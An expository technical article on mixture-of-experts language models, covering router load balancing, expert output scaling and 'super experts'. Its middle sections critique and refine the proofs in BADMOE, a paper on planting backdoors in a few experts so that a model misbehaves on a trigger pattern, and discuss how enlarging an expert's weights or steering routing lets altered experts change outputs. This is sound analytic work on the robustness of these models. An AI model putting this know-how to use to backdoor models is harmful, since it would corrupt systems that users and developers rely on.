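Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out how long a neglected expert needs to come back. Take two experts, both of which always run, and let p be the softmax probability of the neglected one. If using it more would now lower the loss by a steady amount Δ per unit of probability, relative to the other expert, then in continuous time

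dp/dt = 2 p² (1 − p)² Δ

One factor of p appears because the expert's gate weight scales down the gradient. The other comes from the softmax, where changing a score barely changes a probability near zero. From a small starting value ε, recovery takes roughly 1 / (2εΔ), so an expert starting at 0.1 percent needs about ten times as long as one starting at 1 percent.

With more experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts that hold most of the probability also perform worst, the router moves weight away from them, and the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

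Xu and colleagues also proved that concentration is temporary in a simplified model. The router can drive some probabilities toward zero if the experts never change, but experts that learn at any positive rate remove the remaining error before that happens, so every probability settles above zero. The proof assumes that all experts run, that they share one target and that training can set their outputs freely. A top-k layer violates the first assumption, and the experts it doesn't select get none of the signal that drives recovery. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) describes a simple system that shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing the change that set off an imbalance isn't enough to undo it.

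To test the role of the gradient in a real network, Xu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with eight experts per layer and k = 2, without any load balancing. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5 and 4 percent and timed its return to 5 percent, which took a mean of 796 training steps, with runs cut off at 1,024. They repeated the runs after equalizing, for one class of text, the router gradients of the neglected expert and its main competitor. Recovery took 44 steps longer on average (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 58), an increase of only about 6 percent. The gradient difference clearly helps, but most of the recovery in these models must come from other changes during training.

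### Four ways to spread the load

The oldest of the common remedies adds a second term to the loss:

L_aux = λ N Σ_i f_i P_i

N is the number of routed experts, f_i is the share of the batch's selections that go to expert i (its load divided by k), and P_i is the average softmax probability that the router gives it. The constant λ sets the strength of the term, and Chaudhari and colleagues used 0.01 in their small models.

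Suppose the first of four experts gets 70 percent of the selections and the others 10 percent each, with average probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The sum is 0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.43, and multiplying by N gives 1.72. An even layer would give 1. The counts f_i jump rather than change smoothly, so the gradient comes only through the probabilities. For a token whose own probabilities match the averages, the gradient for each score is

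N p_j ( f_j − Σ_i f_i p_i )

apart from λ and a division by the number of tokens. This equals 0.594 for the first expert and −0.198 for each of the others. Training subtracts the gradient, so the first score falls and the other three rise, whether or not those experts ran. That repairs the missing gradient in the router, though an expert's own weights still learn nothing until the router selects it.

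Choosing λ is awkward. Too small a value has little effect, as *Slicing and Dicing* warns. Too large a value can harm the main task when balancing conflicts with specialization, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). The side effect on the router is visible in its weights. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* compares two models that differ only in the balancing rule. With the auxiliary loss, the average cosine similarity between the router's rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers examined, against 0.13 to 0.32 without it. (A cosine of 1 means that two rows point the same way.)

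The study treats this as damage to the router's ability to tell experts apart, which may overstate the harm. Some of the extra similarity could come from a vector shared by every row, which shifts all the scores equally and so changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves, for a simplified balancing loss, that the router comes to ignore any direction common to all inputs because that direction ends up adding the same amount to every score.

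The second remedy leaves the loss alone and adjusts the selection biases described earlier. After each training step, every expert's bias changes by a small fixed amount u:

b_i ← b_i + u · sign( 1/N − f_i )

Each step raises the bias of underloaded experts by u and lowers that of overloaded ones by the same amount. Because the bias affects only the selection, it sends no gradient into the router. With u = 0.001, an underloaded expert would need 300 steps to gain the bias of 0.3 in the earlier example. One drawback is that a token may go to an expert the router ranked lower. Another is that the rule balances whole batches, so a single document can still overload a few experts. DeepSeek-V3 therefore adds an auxiliary loss that evens out the load within each sequence.

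The following results from *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* are for four models with a billion weights each, trained on 50 billion tokens each. The second column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average expert's, averaged over layers.

| Balancing rule | Busiest expert's excess load | Training perplexity | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 52.6% | 15.09 | 20.54 |
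| Biases and per-sequence loss | 10.2% | 15.03 | 20.44 |
| Biases alone | 8.4% | 15.01 | 20.40 |
| Biases, with running averages as router | 3.7% | 15.40 | 21.01 |

The last model has no trained router. It keeps a running average of the tokens each expert has received and sends a new token to the experts whose averages it most resembles. It had the most even load but the worst predictions, with the largest losses on rare words and on tokens that fell between the experts' averages. The biases gave a more even load and better predictions than the auxiliary loss, but the perplexity gap is only about half a percent and was measured at one model size, so it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

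A third remedy caps the number of tokens an expert may process in a batch. With M tokens and a capacity factor c, the limit is

C = c k M / N

For 1,000 tokens, k = 2, eight experts and c = 1.25, each expert takes at most 312 tokens. Usually, a token that arrives after an expert is full loses that expert's contribution and continues along the residual stream. This protects the hardware from overload but skips some computation. It also makes one token's result depend on the others in its batch, which can become a security problem when different users share a batch. A cap does little for neglected experts, because the layer drops the surplus tokens instead of sending them to other experts. Xu and colleagues also ran their recovery test with c = 1.25, and the mean recovery time was 811 steps, close to the 796 without a cap (though from fewer runs).

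The fourth remedy, expert-choice routing, selects tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Each expert takes the C tokens that score highest for it, so every expert has the same load. The number of experts per token then varies, and some tokens may get none. The method also suits text generation poorly, because whether an expert takes a token depends on the scores of other tokens, including later ones that a model generating one token at a time doesn't have yet. A related method, BASE Layers, treats the whole batch as an assignment problem with equal quotas for each expert. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons favoured expert choice in some configurations and token choice in others, and it proposes blending the two kinds of balancing.

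OLMoE and Mixtral use the auxiliary loss and a second penalty that keeps the router's scores from growing too large. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 use selection biases.

### How uneven the load remains

Even with these remedies, trained models route tokens unevenly. *TopoEP* (2026) measured expert load in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B. In most layers, a few experts received several times what they would under uniform routing, and the others received much less. The busiest experts were fairly stable. From one small portion of data to the next, 15.9 percent of each layer's top eight changed on mathematics problems, and 20.0 percent on code.

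*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) found that one expert took up to 20 percent of the load and stayed dominant from batch to batch. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) measured token-weighted imbalance in an older model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B. On this measure, where 1 is perfect balance, the 95th percentile across layers and batches exceeded 10.

Which experts are used most also depends on the task. In one layer of Meta's Llama 4, *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) found some experts that were heavily used on every subject of a standard exam-style test and others that were heavily used only on particular subjects. When the same questions were in Chinese, five or six experts were heavily used across subjects, but only two of them were among the most used in English.

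Part of the explanation is that the auxiliary loss and the biases balance load over a training batch, which mixes many kinds of text. If half a batch is code and half is prose, one expert can handle all the code and another all the prose, and their training load is perfectly balanced. But a user who sends only code then puts all of it on one expert. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* shows this pattern in its own models. Balancing across experts alone made the total loads more uniform, but which experts were active then varied a good deal between benchmarks. Word frequency also contributes. A few tokens make up much of any text, and *CRAFT* (2026) gives this as a cause of busy and idle experts in every layer.

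Some of this unevenness is desirable. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* describes mild imbalance as natural in a well-trained model, because the experts differ. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* separates two aims that the auxiliary loss combines. The first is to prevent collapse so that the experts learn, which can be achieved even if some experts are used more than others. The second is to keep every GPU equally busy so that the hardware is used efficiently. Operators can manage this after training by copying busy experts onto several GPUs or rearranging them, without changing the router. Expert load and GPU load can also differ. In the model with the dominant expert, the GPU that held that expert was not the most heavily loaded, since each GPU held several experts.

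The experts that receive the most tokens vary with the text, so a load profile measured on general text can miss experts that the router selects only for one language or subject. An alteration to those experts could go unnoticed.

### Equal load, unequal outputs

None of the four remedies measures what an expert produces. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* explains that the values and gradients of balancing losses depend on router scores, probabilities and selection counts, not on the expert outputs E_i(x). The same is true of the two balancing losses that Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017. The concern in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* is that balancing gives the router no information about whether a different set of experts would have predicted a particular token better. Balancing can give underused experts some training by making them run more often, but it doesn't train the router to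 prefer them on the tokens where they would help.

The same gap leaves the size of an expert's output unchecked. Multiplying an expert's down matrix by ten doesn't change any f_i, P_i or bias for the same inputs to the layer. The capacity limit still drops the same tokens, and under expert-choice routing each expert still receives the same tokens. An expert with exactly the average load can therefore supply nearly all of the routed sum for every token it processes.

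During training, the main loss depends on expert outputs through the term E_j(x) − h. But on any one token, expert j affects h only through the product g_j E_j(x), so the loss can be just as low with a small gate weight on a long output vector as with a large gate weight on a short one.

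## Does an expert with large enough weights take over the layer? The proof and its limits

The router's choices do not depend on what an expert produces, so an expert with large enough weights should dominate the others whenever it runs. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) set out to prove this in *BADMOE*, which describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a few experts so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains a particular pattern. The first version, from April 2025, defined a "dominating expert" and argued that suitable weights can turn an expert into one. The current version replaces that argument with a more modest inequality.

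The intuition behind the original proof is right, but its definition of dominance is seriously flawed because an expert can satisfy it even when the layer's output is the exact opposite of that expert's contribution. A short argument about vector lengths avoids this problem and needs almost none of the proof's assumptions.

### The definition and the proof

The proof concerns a layer with two active experts. Each expert is linear and returns a single number, and the gate weights are constants, so the layer's output is

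y = g_1 (w_1 · x) + g_2 (w_2 · x)

The input x has a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Expert 1 dominates if, for every tolerance ε > 0, the distribution of y is within ε of the distribution of expert 1's contribution alone.

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

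D(P ‖ Q) = average under P of ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.020. In the proof, P is the distribution of the layer's output and Q is the distribution of expert 1's contribution.

Any weighted sum of the entries of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so both contributions and their total are Gaussian. Suppose their means are zero. Let r be the standard deviation of expert 2's contribution divided by that of expert 1's, and let c be the correlation between the two contributions. The variance of y is then V = 1 + 2cr + r² times the variance of expert 1's contribution. For two zero-mean Gaussians whose variances have the ratio V, the divergence is ½(V − 1 − ln V), which gives

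D = ½ ( 2cr + r² − ln(1 + 2cr + r²) )

With uncorrelated contributions of equal size (c = 0, r = 1), the divergence is about 0.153. If expert 2's contribution is a tenth the size of expert 1's, the divergence falls to about 0.000025.

The last step lets w_1 grow without limit while holding everything else fixed. Expert 1's contribution spreads out, r shrinks toward zero, V approaches 1 and the divergence approaches zero. The conclusion still holds if the contributions have nonzero means. This adds a term to the divergence, half the squared ratio of expert 2's mean contribution to expert 1's standard deviation, which also approaches zero. The one extra condition is that w_1 must grow in a direction in which the inputs vary. If every input had the same first entry, enlarging only the first entry of w_1 would shift expert 1's contribution by a constant without spreading it out.

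### Where the proof falls short

The proof establishes a weaker claim than the definition requires. The definition takes one expert with fixed weights and requires a divergence below every positive tolerance, which is possible only if the divergence is exactly zero. The argument about growing weights shows that for each tolerance, some weights bring the divergence below it, and a smaller tolerance needs larger weights. With uncorrelated contributions, a tolerance of 0.001 needs expert 1's contribution to be about four times as large as expert 2's. No finite ratio brings the divergence to exactly zero.

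Choosing one tolerance in advance would fix this. An expert with finite weights can dominate to within 0.001, for example, and the proof shows that such experts exist in the two-expert layer.

The assumption of constant gate weights is harder to justify, because real gate weights depend on x. Each contribution is then a linear function of x multiplied by another function of x, and the product is generally not Gaussian. The two experts also jointly process only the tokens routed to both of them. Those tokens occupy a region of input space with sharp edges, so their distribution wouldn't be Gaussian even if that of the layer's inputs were.

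The evidence for Gaussian inputs is also weak. Wang and colleagues ran one Wikipedia document through a mixture-of-experts model, picked 20 entries of the hidden state in a middle layer at random, and plotted their distributions, which looked roughly bell-shaped. But the proof requires weighted sums of all the entries to be Gaussian, and plots of separate entries can't show that. Suppose one entry is Gaussian with mean zero, and another is the same number with its sign flipped on a random half of the tokens. Both entries are Gaussian, but their sum is zero on half the tokens, so it isn't Gaussian.

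*Expected Attention* (2025), a study of how to reduce language models' memory use, offers broader but qualified support. It reports that the vectors just before the feed-forward layers are approximately Gaussian, apart from a few outliers with heavy tails. It also cites earlier work in which values in the middle of these layers looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The outliers matter more here than the bulk of the distribution, because a planted behaviour needs to work on only a few unusual tokens.

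Real experts are not linear either. Where a SwiGLU expert's gate entries are large and positive, silu has almost no effect on them, and each entry of the output is roughly quadratic in x. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found this regime in the feed-forward layers that produce extreme values in Llama 2, a model without separate experts. For the most strongly amplified entries, the output was close to

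λ (s · x)²

for a single direction s and a large constant λ. With Gaussian inputs, this expression never changes sign, so it can't have a zero-mean Gaussian distribution.

An expert returns a vector of several thousand entries, and it may dominate some entries but not others. If expert 1 contributes (10, 0.1) and expert 2 contributes (1, 1), expert 1 supplies most of the first entry and expert 2 most of the second. A definition of dominance for single numbers therefore doesn't determine which expert dominates the layer.

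These objections don't refute the idea that a huge contribution swamps a modest one. The Gaussian and linear assumptions mainly provide a convenient formula for the divergence, and they weaken the proof less than its choice of what to compare does.

### Similar distributions, different outputs

Two quantities can have the same distribution and still differ on every token. For example, if z is Gaussian with mean zero, −z has the same distribution.

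Suppose the two contributions are equally large and have a correlation of −0.5. Then V = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the divergence is zero for expert 1 and, by symmetry, for expert 2. Both experts therefore count as dominating the same layer, yet removing either one changes the output, on average, by as much as that expert's whole contribution. For example, let a and b be independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, and let expert 1 contribute a and expert 2 contribute −0.5a + 0.866b. The layer's output, 0.5a + 0.866b, has the same distribution as a. But when a = 1 and b = −1, expert 1 contributes 1 and the output is −0.366.

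If expert 2's contribution is always −2 times expert 1's, the output is the negative of expert 1's contribution. Expert 1's divergence is again zero, so expert 1 dominates under the definition. Expert 2's divergence is 0.318, even though its contribution is twice as large and determines the output's sign on every token.

The table compares the divergence with how often the layer's output and expert 1's contribution have opposite signs. In each row, r is also the typical size of the error from replacing the output with expert 1's contribution, as a fraction of that contribution.

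| r | c | Divergence for expert 1 | Tokens with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.000025 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0028 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.013 | 14.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.153 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

A tiny divergence can also occur with an appreciable error. When r = 0.1 and the contributions are uncorrelated, the divergence is only 0.000025, but the typical error is 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the divergence is over a hundred times as large, although the error is the same size and the signs agree slightly more often.

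Taken literally, the definition requires the divergence to be exactly zero. With zero means, this happens only if V = 1, which requires either r = 0 or r = −2c. In the first case, expert 2's contribution never varies and so is always zero. In the second, the contributions partly cancel, and the total varies as much as expert 1's contribution alone. Oddly, then, when both experts contribute, only the counterexamples strictly meet the definition of dominance.

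### A bound from lengths alone

Comparing the vectors themselves, one token at a time, avoids these difficulties. Let u be one expert's weighted contribution on a token, g_i E_i(x), and let v be the sum of all the other contributions. The layer's output is h = u + v. Suppose u is R times as long as all the other contributions together, counting their lengths separately and adding them up, with R above 1. A sum of vectors is never longer than the total of their lengths, so

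‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ / R

Keeping only u leaves an error of h − u = v. The length of this error is at most 1/R of the length of u and at most 1/(R − 1) of the length of h, which can be shorter than u if the contributions partly cancel. At R = 10, these limits are 10 and 11.1 percent.

The angle between u and the output h is also at most arcsin(1/R), or 5.7 degrees at R = 10. If u and h are drawn as arrows from the same point, the tip of h must lie in a ball of radius ‖u‖/R around the tip of u. The angle is largest when h lies along a line that just touches the ball, and the sine of that angle is 1/R.

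If v includes only the routed experts, R follows directly from the routed share q:

R = q / (1 − q)

| Routed share | R | Largest error, relative to u | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 66.7% | 41.8° |
| 75% | 3 | 33.3% | 19.5° |
| 90.9% | 10 | 10% | 5.7° |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% | 3.0° |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | 0.6° |

At a share of 50 percent or less, the bound doesn't limit the angle, because the other contributions could cancel this one or reverse the output. In the example where expert 2 contributes −2 times what expert 1 does, the length ratio R is 0.5 for expert 1 and 2 for expert 2. The output has the same sign as the contribution from expert 2, which has the larger ratio.

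These limits describe the worst case. Suppose seven other experts make contributions of equal length, all at right angles to each other and to u. Their sum is √7, or about 2.6, times as long as each one. With R = 10, the angle between u and the output is then 2.2 degrees instead of the worst-case 5.7 degrees.

The argument holds for any number of experts of any kind, and for any router and distribution of inputs. It also defines dominance separately for each token: an expert may have R = 50 on one token and R = 0.01 on the next. A useful measurement would therefore give the fraction of tokens on which R exceeds a chosen value, and the highest values found. To compare an expert with everything the next layer receives, v should also include the shared experts' output and the incoming residual stream.

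### How an expert's weights set its output size

An expert's output is proportional to its down matrix, so multiplying that matrix by a number a also multiplies R by a wherever the expert runs. In the earlier example of a tenfold enlargement, the enlarged expert's contribution had length 2.69 and the other expert's had length 0.731. The enlarged expert therefore had R = 3.7 and a routed share of 79 percent, and the routed sum pointed 15 degrees away from that expert's contribution.

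Scaling all of an expert's matrices has a larger effect, which depends on the type of expert. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) defined SwiGLU and several related layers, which have three matrices instead of the original feed-forward layer's two. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. The table gives the factor by which one intermediate entry's part of the output grows when a is above 1. The factors are for a positive gate entry or, in the two-matrix layer, a positive intermediate entry.

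| Expert | Output | Down matrix × a | All matrices × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, two matrices | D max(Ux, 0) | a | a² |
| GLU | D ( σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux ) | a | between a² and 2a² |
| Bilinear | D ( Gx ⊙ Ux ) | a | a³ |
| ReGLU | D ( max(Gx, 0) ⊙ Ux ) | a | a³ |
| SwiGLU | D ( silu(Gx) ⊙ Ux ) | a | between a³ and 2a³ |

For SwiGLU, doubling all three matrices makes the parts of the output with positive gate entries about 8 to 10 times larger. Parts with strongly negative gate entries shrink, because silu approaches zero as its input becomes more negative. At a gate entry of −3, the doubling leaves only 42 percent of the original value. Scaling all three matrices therefore changes both the direction and the length of an expert's output, while scaling only the down matrix changes just the length.

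If eight experts make contributions of equal length, one contribution has to grow 70-fold to reach R = 10 against the other seven. That takes a 70-fold increase in the expert's down matrix alone, or only about a fourfold increase in each of its three matrices.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 cap intermediate entries at 100 in absolute value, which weakens this cubic growth. Once the entries reach the cap, the output grows only in proportion to the down matrix, however much larger the gate and up matrices become. K3's experts have 3,072 intermediate entries, so the vector that reaches the down matrix can't be longer than 100 × √3,072, or about 5,500.

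For a SwiGLU expert without such limits, the weights also put a ceiling on the output. Write ‖D‖ for the greatest factor by which the down matrix can lengthen a vector, and likewise for the other two matrices. Since |silu(z)| is never larger than |z|,

‖E(x)‖ ≤ ‖D‖ ‖G‖ ‖U‖ ‖x‖²

Apart from its learned constants, RMSNorm fixes the length of the d-entry vector x at √d, so the last factor is d. The ceiling will usually be far above any output that occurs in practice, because it assumes that all three matrices stretch the same input as much as they can.

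The size of one matrix is a poor guide to the size of an expert's output. Dividing a SwiGLU expert's up matrix by ten and multiplying its down matrix by ten leaves the output unchanged, provided no limit applies. An unusually large down matrix may therefore be harmless, and a down matrix of ordinary size may belong to an expert whose up matrix someone has enlarged.

Changing the router cannot hide a rescaled expert in the same way. Tran and colleagues studied when two sets of weights make a softmax-gated layer compute the same function. They proved that, when all experts run and special cases such as duplicate experts are excluded, the two sets can differ only by the order of the experts, a common shift in all the scores, or changes inside an expert that leave its output the same. For top-k routing with k above 1, they proved a similar result, under stronger conditions, for the tokens that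 each expert receives.

The two-expert example shows why. If the first expert's output is multiplied by ten, lowering its score by ln 10, or 2.3, restores the original ratio between the two contributions, so the routed sum points in its old direction. But because the weights must still add up to 1, the sum becomes 2.9 times as long on the example's token. On a token with original weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it becomes only 1.1 times as long, so no fixed correction would suit both tokens. If the layer runs only some of its experts, the lower score may also stop the router from selecting the enlarged expert.

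### When one contribution swamps the residual stream

RMSNorm divides the stream by its overall size, so an oversized contribution doesn't make the next layer's input any larger. In a vector of 4,096 entries, no normalized entry can exceed √4,096, or 64, before the learned constants are applied. The division keeps the numbers manageable, but it also shrinks everything else in the stream.

Suppose a token's residual stream has length 100 and an expert adds a contribution of length 1,000 at right angles to it. The new stream has length 1,005. After normalization, the stream's earlier contents reach the next layer at about a tenth of their previous strength. Later layers are also less able to correct the result. In the earlier example, a perpendicular contribution of length 10 turned a stream of length 100 by about 6 degrees. The same contribution would turn this stream by only 0.6 degrees.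 If the large contribution is still there at the model's output, it shrinks the rest of the stream in the same way, because a final RMSNorm comes before the prediction of the next token.

Sun and colleagues observed this kind of swamping in ordinary Llama and Qwen models. Early layers gave a few tokens extreme values in a small number of entries. Most later layers changed those entries by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the extreme values persisted until a late layer cancelled them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, normalization turned the affected tokens' varied representations into nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities close to 1.

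That last result depends on the extreme values keeping nearly the same proportions from token to token. An altered expert whose large outputs point in different directions for different tokens would still outweigh the old content of the stream, but it wouldn't reduce all its tokens to one vector.

A second normalization, applied to a layer's output before it joins the stream, limits the damage. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, with and without this step. It cut the largest value in the stream from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. They also replaced RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately, so one huge entry doesn't shrink the others. This gave a largest value of 153 and a perplexity of 10.0.

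These models had no experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, normalizing the combined output would limit how far the layer can move the residual stream, but an expert that supplied 99 percent of the sum would still determine nearly all of its direction. To limit how much one expert can outweigh the others, the layer would have to normalize or cap each expert's output before adding them.

### The bound that replaced the proof

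The current version of *BADMOE* no longer claims that an altered expert takes over the layer. Instead, it limits how much altered experts can change the layer's output. Suppose someone changes a set A of experts, so that expert i now returns E_i(x) + Δ_i(x). With the layer's input and the router's decisions unchanged, the output changes by exactly

Δh = Σ_{i in A and T} g_i Δ_i(x)

The sum covers the altered experts that the router selected. If Γ is the largest length of any Δ_i(x), and m is the routing mass of the altered experts (the total of their gate weights on this token), then

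‖Δh‖ ≤ Γ m

For example, if the altered experts have a combined gate weight of 0.05 and none of their outputs changes by more than 2, the layer's output changes by at most 0.1. The result holds for nonlinear experts, any number of altered experts and any distribution of inputs. Unaltered shared experts make no difference because their output does not change. Wang and colleagues also bound Γ using the changes in the experts' weights. If expert i's output changes by at most L_i per unit of change in its weights, and those weights change by δ_i, then Γ is at most the largest L_i δ_i.

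The bound implies that small changes to an expert with little routing mass have little direct effect, so an attacker who makes such changes to rarely used experts would want the router to favour those experts on chosen inputs. Wang and colleagues call this a routing bottleneck. They say that more routing mass makes a larger effect possible but does not guarantee the answer the attacker wants.

However, low routing mass does not protect against large changes. Multiplying an expert's down matrix by a factor a changes its output by (a − 1) E_i(x), so Γ grows with a. An expert with a gate weight of 0.01 and an output of length 1 normally contributes 0.01. If its output becomes 1,001 times as long, the layer's output moves by 10. When only one expert is altered, the inequality becomes an equality, and a large enough change can always offset a small gate weight.

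When several experts are altered, the layer's output may change by much less than the bound allows. If two experts have equal gate weights and their outputs change by equal and opposite vectors, the layer's output doesn't change, even though the bound allows twice the effect of either one.

The inequality also can't show dominance, because it compares the altered layer with the original layer and leaves out the size of the other contributions. A change of length 10 could overwhelm a routed sum of length 1 or barely affect one of length 1,000. In the current version's tests, the two altered experts averaged between 3 and 27 percent of the routed share on triggered prompts, depending on the model. Shares could be much higher on a few tokens, but the averages don't suggest that the attack needs an expert to dominate the layer throughout a prompt. The first version supported its claim of dominance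 with two-dimensional maps of hidden states, which can show that triggered inputs form a separate cluster but don't measure how much any expert contributed.

The size of the change relative to the residual stream limits its direct effect on the next layer. If the unaltered stream after the layer has length B, and Γm is smaller than B, the alteration rotates the stream by at most arcsin(Γm / B). For example, with a routing mass of 0.2, a largest output change of 50 and a stream of length 100, the rotation is at most 5.7 degrees.

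This bound covers one token at one layer. It excludes the effects of BadMoE's changes to the attention modules, which can alter the layer's input and the router's decisions. Even when only experts have changed, the small turn may push a later router's score past the cutoff for selection. A different expert then runs at full weight, and the resulting change can be much larger than the one that caused it.

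## Experts with extreme outputs in trained models

Ordinary training, without any tampering, sometimes produces an expert whose outputs are far larger than those of the rest. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found between one and ten such experts in each of four open models and named them super experts. A model can depend heavily on these experts even though they hold a tiny fraction of its weights. Removing them ruins the model, while removing the same number of randomly chosen experts has almost no effect.

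### How to identify a super expert

Su and colleagues run sample text through the model and look at what each expert's down matrix produces, before the gate weight multiplies it. For each expert, they record the largest absolute value that any single entry of this output reaches on any token. Call this number a. An expert is a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- Its a is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model.
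- Its a is more than a tenth of the largest a in the model.
- It is in a layer where massive activations form.

Massive activations are the lasting extreme values in the residual stream described in the previous section. They can be up to 100,000 times as large as other entries.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Largest values of a | A tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 744, 540, 430, 63.5 | 74.4 |
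| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 1,424, 462, 112.5 | 142.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | 5,600, 302 | 560 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 616, 536, 171, 143 | 61.6 |

The two DeepSeek totals include shared experts. In the first three models, a wide gap separates the super experts from the others. Su and colleagues found the same number of super experts when they varied the second condition from 7 to 10 percent of the largest value and the percentile from 95 to 99.9. They did not report this check for DeepSeek-R1, where the boundary is less clear. The weakest of its ten super experts had a value of at most 67, just above the cutoff of 61.6.

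Su and colleagues found that the same experts met the conditions on English, Chinese, mathematics and code in the models they checked. Qwen3-30B-A3B also had the same three super experts on legal and medical text, and in the base model and three later versions. Some experts in the last layers also have extreme outputs, but they fail the third condition, and in Qwen3 the set of such experts changes with the text.

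### From one expert's output to the attention pattern

The effect begins with the first token of a text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the super experts very high scores for this token but spreads its scores fairly evenly for other tokens. An unusually large weight in the super expert's down matrix then produces an extreme output value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Three experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0), build up the massive activation in turn. In Mixtral, a single expert in layer 1 produces it.

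If an expert's output vector has an entry of 744 on some token, the vector's length is at least 744. By the length-ratio bound in the previous section, that expert probably supplies nearly all of the routed sum on that token, although Su and colleagues did not measure routed shares.

The next step happens in the attention layers, which each have several heads. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention shares that sum to 1, and the head adds up the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share regardless of its meaning.

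Earlier research on models without experts suggests why attention sinks form. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to add. If that token's value vector is very short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

A massive activation makes the first token suitable for this purpose. RMSNorm shrinks the rest of that token's stream, and its query, key and value vectors are short as a result. But its key closely matches the direction of other tokens' queries, so the token still receives most of the attention. The measurements behind this step come from Llama 2 7B, which has no experts, so applying it to mixture-of-experts models is partly an inference.

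The removal experiments support the rest of the chain. When Su and colleagues skipped all three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations disappeared. To measure the effect on attention, they compared each head's attention to the first token before and after the removal:

decay = 1 − average over heads of (attention share after / attention share before)

If a head's share falls from 0.8 to 0.08, its decay is 0.9. The average decay in Qwen3 stayed near or above 0.9 across the layers.

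This shows that the sinks depend on the super experts. It does not prove that losing the sinks causes the harm to the model, since the same experts might have other functions. A more direct test would remove the experts and then restore the missing massive activation by hand.

The dependence extends to individual weights. Su and colleagues traced the extreme output of each of the three super experts in Qwen3 to one weight in its down matrix. All three weights feed the same entry of the residual stream. Removing these three weights, out of about 30 billion, made the model repeat itself when asked to solve a simple equation. The evidence is sample answers rather than benchmark scores, so it shows that the damage is severe but doesn't measure it.

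### What happens without them

In the main experiments, Su and colleagues left out a super expert whenever the router selected it. They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from the whole model or only from the layers containing super experts. The first three rows below give average accuracy on nine standard tests. The last two give averages on five harder tests, on which the models reason at length before answering.

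| Model | Experts removed | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Random, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 70.21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 67.68 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 68.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 75.51 |

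Qwen3's perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing random experts left it at 8.71. Among the nine standard tests, the largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, where Qwen3's score fell from 89.61 to 42.38.

The reasoning models often repeated phrases until they hit the length limit, without reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 percent on a four-option science test where guessing would score 25 percent, so the low scores largely reflect missing answers. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which would have been little indication of this failure.

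Su and colleagues suggest that super experts help a model detect where a text should end. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into more interpretable features, on a small Llama model without experts. The features most closely linked to that model's extreme weights were strongly active on the token that marks the end of a text. This is only weak evidence about much larger mixture-of-experts models.

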